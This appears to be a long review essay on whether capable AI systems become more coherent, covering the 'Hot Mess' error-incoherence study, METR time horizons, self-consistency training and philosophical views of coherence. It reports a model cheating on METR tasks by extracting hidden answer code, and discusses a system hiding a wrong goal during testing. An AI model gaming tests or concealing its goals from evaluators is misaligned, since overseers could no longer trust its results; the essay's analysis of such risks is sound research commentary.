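|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 100 g too high | 0.1 g too high |
| Standard deviation of the readings | 10 g | 1 g |
| Bias² | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence | 1% | 99% |

The second scale is more accurate and its readings vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because it has almost no systematic error, so nearly all of its small error is random.

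Error-incoherence is simple to interpret for programming tasks, where a model's code either passes or fails each test. If the code fails a test in a share *p* of attempts, the error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*, the share of attempts that pass. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, a new attempt at the same test would pass. Hägele and colleagues use a different formula for multiple-choice questions, but it also splits the error into bias and variance.

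### Longer reasoning and more varied mistakes

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety. Each model attempted each task about 30 times. Sonnet 4's answer to one question about being disconnected switched between A and B on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it varied so much.

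On every kind of task, models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this, because models think longer about hard questions and also get them wrong more often. To rule that out, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of a model's attempts at each question with the shorter half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

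This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument supports and several others that seem plausible only after a long argument. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. In a separate experiment, allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that length isn't the cause.

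Averaging several attempts also reduces the variance in proportion to their number, but doesn't change the bias. This works only when attempts can be repeated safely. If an agent deletes a customer's files in one attempt, averaging it with other attempts won't restore them.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions. In Meta's Llama 3 models, errors didn't become more incoherent with size, even on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

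### Walking to the bottom of a valley

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to pursue a goal that they could define exactly. The task was like walking to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, except that four numbers describe the walker's position instead of two. A simple program always stepped downhill, in steps of equal length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the program's walks and trained models of different sizes to predict its next step from its current position. Then they let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

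Larger models finished closer to the lowest point. But as models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to keep moving towards it.

The experiment is neat, but it is weak evidence. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the smaller models got stuck because they couldn't follow the path. Their bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. Each model also always took the same step from the same position, so the experiment measured scatter between starting points rather than between repeated attempts, which is a different kind of inconsistency from the one measured in the other experiments. The models were also small. The largest Qwen3 model in the study was more than 6,000 times as large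 as the largest of them.

### Is this the incoherence that people worried about?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues goals. A machine far more capable than people might make only tiny, random errors. It would score as highly incoherent but could still carry out its plans very well. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best policy, as it is in rock, paper, scissors.

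The critic also says that larger models' errors mostly became more coherent or stayed about the same, so the paper's emphasis on the exceptions was misleading. Sohl-Dickstein replied that in two of the three main comparisons, greater intelligence clearly went with more incoherence. But those two were his survey and the experiment with the valley. Only the third measured real language models, and its results were mixed. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors less random, has better support.

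Sohl-Dickstein, an author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. He also apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The team hadn't studied how few errors models make, or whether the mistakes within one attempt are related. An earlier abstract used "incoherence", but the revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this narrower measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

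Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. Almost none of the possible systems that produce text or actions step by step would steadily pursue a fixed goal. The critic answered that almost none of them would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work for every such property. But if so, we can't tell from the argument whether training will instil steady pursuit of a goal before it instils the right goal.

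The measure could still help detect a wrong goal. Another commenter argued that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal would steer towards the same wrong outcome every time, so its failures would appear as bias. If most of a model's error is variance, that is weak evidence that it has no such goal. The evidence is only weak because a system that hid its goal during testing would make only ordinary mistakes, which could be as random as any other model's.

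### How long a task can an AI finish?

The research organisation METR measures something closer to sustained pursuit of a goal. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software and that each model attempts each task six times. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

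Finishing a long task takes some consistency. If an agent had a 1% chance of making an irreparable mistake at each step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task less than once in 20,000 attempts. To manage longer tasks, it has to make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for some of them it had only guesses of how long a person would need.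 In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

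Everyday work also seems harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents' horizon on this work was therefore only a few hours, even though METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts like METR's make AI look far more capable at real work than it is. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but success rose quickly on OpenAI's tasks as well.

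### Failing the same way, or cheating

METR's GPT-5 results show how time horizons relate to error-incoherence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, those tasks would account for a third of its failures, and a fresh attempt would fix half of those, or one in six of all its failures. Its error-incoherence would then be about 17%, so most of its error would count as bias. But this is probably because some tasks were too hard for it, not because it consistently pursued a wrong goal.

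Models sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. An agent that works around a test to get a high score may be pursuing that score consistently. Hägele and colleagues accept that such errors could be consistent. They believe their own tasks rewarded the right things, but worry that bias would come to dominate where designers rewarded the wrong ones.

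### Google with ten employees

Some of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" for two different properties. A commenter on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* suggests that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The commenter proposes two terms: "relative coherence" for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to coordinate many things towards some end.

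Capability and consistency can move in opposite directions. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of it that the system uses coherently. A firm of ten people that wastes 10% of its effort gets the work of nine, while a firm of 100,000 that wastes 60% still gets the work of 40,000. The larger firm is less coherent but could easily drive the smaller one out of business.

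The 2023 survey mixed these properties. Another commenter points out that its first two questions favour anything with one simple aim, so a thermostat would score higher than Google. The third question is whether a system's parts work against one another. A person with many complicated values could score badly on the first two questions but well on the third. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution would score badly on the third.

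A model might lose some relative coherence as it learns, like a student who memorises a theorem well enough to do the exercises without seeing how it connects to the rest of her mathematics. She is better at mathematics than before, but her knowledge fits together less well. Absolute coherence is harder for a capable system to do without, because however much it knew, it couldn't finish long, unfamiliar tasks unless it could break them into problems it could solve and put the results together. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do this, so the convergent claim is much more plausible for absolute coherence than for relative coherence.

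Even then, a model that pursues each task steadily needn't have one goal behind all of them. The commenter who proposed the two terms doubts that people direct their projects more toward a single purpose as they become more capable, since they can take up a new interest unrelated to their old ones. A model that spends a day fixing one user's software and then plans another user's wedding may be highly consistent within each job without needing a goal that connects the two.

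## Can consistency by itself produce general competence?

An AI system needs some consistency to finish a long job, but that doesn't show that consistency made it capable. The generative claim is that consistency does produce capability, so an agent that became consistent enough would become competent at almost anything.

Freeman identifies general intelligence with a demanding kind of coherence. On his account, an intelligent system interprets new claims in light of old ones, treats its past statements as commitments, and revises them by standards it can also question. He sketches a program that records its reasons for every claim. When two claims conflict, the program works out what would follow from dropping each one, keeps the more coherent version, and records why. For example, if an earlier claim is that lying is always wrong and a later one is that lying to prevent harm is justified,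 the program might settle on the view that lying is generally wrong but may be justified to prevent harm. Freeman thinks a system that kept talking without resolving the conflict would only be simulating intelligence, however sensible it sounded.

This rules out some easy counterexamples. A program that answers "seven" to every question is consistent in one sense, because rewording a question never changes its answer. But it has no reasons for its answers and never revises anything.

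A conscientious astrologer is a harder case. She writes down the grounds for each prediction, and when one fails she looks for the conflict and repairs it, perhaps by giving Saturn more weight. She can explain every change and is willing to debate her methods. She could do this for decades and never predict anything better than chance. Freeman concedes in a footnote that high coherence doesn't guarantee good performance on particular tasks. He expects coherent systems to be more reliable over time, but nobody has yet built one to his design and tested it.

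### A coherent agent with a bad start

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, is coherent. But it also has to start with a prior, which gives some credence to every environment that a computer could simulate.

The prior favours environments with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for predicting a sequence of digits, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, because what it learns depends on what it does.

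They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent always fishes in the same pond and expects this to bring an average reward of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has a credence of 10/11 that if it ever does anything else, it will get nothing for the rest of time. The remaining 1/11 covers all the ordinary possibilities. Trying another pond could therefore be worth at most

$$\tfrac{10}{11} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 1 \approx 0.09$$

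so the agent stays where it is. Experience can't change its mind, because as long as it keeps fishing there, both hypotheses predict exactly the same catches. Its expectations about its own pond become accurate, but it never finds out whether another pond is better.

Leike and Hutter show that a prior like this can make AIXI stick to any computable habit, as long as the habit keeps earning some reward. In a game that rewards each correct guess about a string of 0s and 1s, AIXI might forever get only a third of the digits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half. Its score on the Legg-Hutter measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure has the same weakness, because its weights also depend on the programming language. With some weights, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score.

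One remedy is to make the agent explore. An agent called BayesExp, which adds exploration to AIXI, eventually does nearly as well on average as its situation still allows, whatever its prior. But it has to try things it believes will probably lose it a lot of reward or be very dangerous. Another remedy is to choose a sensible prior, and Leike and Hutter do regard theirs as unnatural. But then the agent's success depends on its prior as well as its coherence.

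### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. A set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the world, like the plot of a good novel. Defenders of coherence usually answer that our beliefs come from many sources, such as sight, memory and other people, and that these sources would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong.

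Whether checking sources against each other improves accuracy depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three people saw a car cross a junction, and each has a 70% chance of being right about whether the light was red or green. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two of them just repeat what the third said, all three always agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

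| Chance that each witness is right | Majority of three independent witnesses is right | Three independent witnesses who all agree are right | Three copies of one witness are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.7% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 22.9% | 40% |

(The third column assumes that red and green were equally likely beforehand.) Agreement is evidence only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and better than chance, and we can't establish that only by checking how well their stories match.

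Even with good witnesses, the more coherent story isn't always more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that it will be, other things being equal. Suppose two stories each consist of three claims, and a different independent witness supports each claim. Before anyone testifies, the chances are as follows.

| | All three claims true | One false | Two false | All three false |
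|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Story B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |

If each witness is ten times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, story A ends up with a 92% chance of being wholly true, and story B with 83%. If each witness is only twice as likely, the order reverses, with 31% for A and 35% for B. The parts of each story fit together just as well as before, so no ranking by fit alone could be right in both cases.

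### Voting among a model's own answers

Language models provide a practical test because one model can answer the same question many times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 solutions to a problem and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM, this raised accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. A correct answer that comes up only 30% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are scattered, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. But voting can't give a model an ability it lacks. A much smaller model scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

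Researchers have since used agreement to train models. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem and rewarded every solution that matched the most common answer, without using the correct answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training, and with two of the three training sets it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers. With the third set, its accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all 32 solutions agreed.

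*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, after similar training on science questions, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0 again.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that this kind of training makes a model certain of whichever answer it already found most likely, right or wrong. If so, it is puzzling that the training helped in one experiment, where voting among 64 answers was right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% afterwards.

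Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adjusts the model using a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in how the model answers it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, while the correct ones add up. To test this, they made some correct labels wrong. The model still moved in the right direction when they did this to 30% of the labels at random, but not when they changed the same share by a rule based on the length of the solutions. Misconceptions that affect many problems should therefore do the most harm. Even where voting worked, training on correct answers gave better results in the end.

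Rewording the questions may help prevent a collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training stayed stable when it compared a model's answers to the original and reworded versions of a question, while performance declined sharply under ordinary majority voting. However, a model with a deep misconception would presumably give the same wrong answer to both versions.

### Labels that predict one another

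Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a richer kind of consistency in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They gave a model about 2,000 to 2,600 unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and used a program to search for the highest-scoring set of true or false labels. The score combined mutual predictability, which measures how confidently the model predicted each label from all the others, with logical consistency, which subtracts points for contradictions such as calling two different answers to one problem correct. The program started with eight random labels, then added or changed one at a time, fixed any contradictions, and usually kept the change only if the score improved. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels.

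The table compares the results with those of CCS, an earlier method that relies only on simple logical consistency.

| Task | CCS | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

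Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to mutual predictability. However, a program can easily achieve mutual predictability alone by giving every claim the same label. On the task of comparing replies, the program almost always did this when the researchers removed the rule against contradictions. Logical consistency therefore prevented uniform labeling, but it provided little information about which replies were better.

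That information came from what the model had already learned. To show this, the researchers invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have known this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. In the same study, five people guessed which of two blog posts was written by a man. Their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, while the model reached about 80%.

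A model may also have learned several concepts that would each produce consistent labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on labeling political statements as true or false. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Sorting statements by party can be as consistent as sorting them by truth, and party was apparently more salient to the model.

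*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for these mixed results. It treats methods like Wen's as ways of making a model's answers more coherent with one another, and proves that they succeed when the model's prior closely approximates the process that produced the data. A language model's prior comes from earlier training on an enormous amount of text. This is a much better starting point than a dogmatic prior gives AIXI, but neither prior came from being coherent.

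Consistency can still be a good target for correcting a particular fault, such as language models' frequent habit of adopting whatever opinion a user expresses. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question containing a leading hint as they would without the hint. This made the models less likely to go along with the user. Because the training used the models' own responses as the target, it should also preserve any mistakes they would have made without the hint.

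### What a competent agent must know

If consistency doesn't produce competence, competence might still produce some consistency. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
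- It has at least two possible actions, and the chance that an action leads to a given state never changes.
- Goals can have up to n steps and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and his team proved that someone who knew how the agent would respond to each goal could work out how the environment behaves. If P is the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate is at most

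$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, a robot might be pushing a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We tell it to aim for either more than 50 openings in 100 pushes or at most 50, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent robot will choose "more than 50". If we keep raising the number, it will switch to "at most" at around 70, so we can estimate how often the door opens from the switching point. With δ at 0.1, the formula bounds the error in this estimate at about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for 10,001 steps.

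The result doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens next, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The method tolerates a good deal of failure, though. The researchers recovered a fairly accurate model of a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the result also holds for agents that see only part of their environment.

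Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality. But if it is competent enough, nearly correct probabilities can be recovered from its choices, and these are also nearly coherent, because the true probabilities are coherent. So a limited kind of consistency follows from competence. The agent can still be badly wrong about rare events, and it may not use the recovered model to plan, or have any beliefs at all. The theorem also doesn't require consistent values, since the agent's goals come from outside. For example, a robot could carry out every order well even if its owner's preferences were circular.

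An agent can be consistent without being generally competent. Theorems like Savage's allow us to describe an agent that satisfies certain axioms as if it had coherent beliefs and maximised expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that this description may fit even an agent that acts at random, which needn't have learned anything about the world.

### Is coherence a by-product?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that people, too, become coherent by aiming at something else. In *Why be rational?* (2005), he argues that we have no general reason to obey requirements of rationality as such. Suppose a man believes both that his train leaves at nine and that it doesn't. The timetable can't adequately support both beliefs, so if he believes only what the evidence supports, the contradiction disappears and he needs no extra rule against contradictions. Kolodny says the pressure we feel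 to be rational comes from what we believe our reasons to be. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, he calls the idea that we must be coherent for its own sake the "Myth of Formal Coherence".

Kolodny's view fits the case of the historian who has good evidence for each claim in her book and also for the statement in her preface that the book contains a few mistakes. It also fits the finding that how much incoherence harms a predictive model depends mainly on how accurate the model is. John Broome disagrees, but according to Daoust (2020), he is convinced that we ought to be consistent but has not found a satisfactory argument for it.

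One objection to the view that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons is that you can be rational without responding to a reason that applies to you. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality* gives the example of food that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the food, but if you have no evidence of it, eating the food may still be rational. A defender of the view could reply that only reasons available to you through your evidence count. Kiesewetter holds the view and denies that rationality is even partly about coherence as such.

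Fogal and Worsnip defend the opposite view in *Which Reasons?*, that coherence and reasonableness are distinct kinds of rationality. The astrologer could be coherent without being reasonable. Daoust (2023) describes a further reply by Worsnip, that coherence matters to how we set up a decision. Someone choosing between a concert and a dinner at the same hour first rules out going to both, without weighing the merits of doing so, and then asks which she has more reason to attend.

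Worsnip's suggestion seems especially useful to a reasoner with little time. If she notices that two of her beliefs conflict, she can tell that one is false before she knows which, so she knows where to look for a mistake. Kolodny could accept this, since the reasoner would still need evidence about the world to decide which belief to give up.
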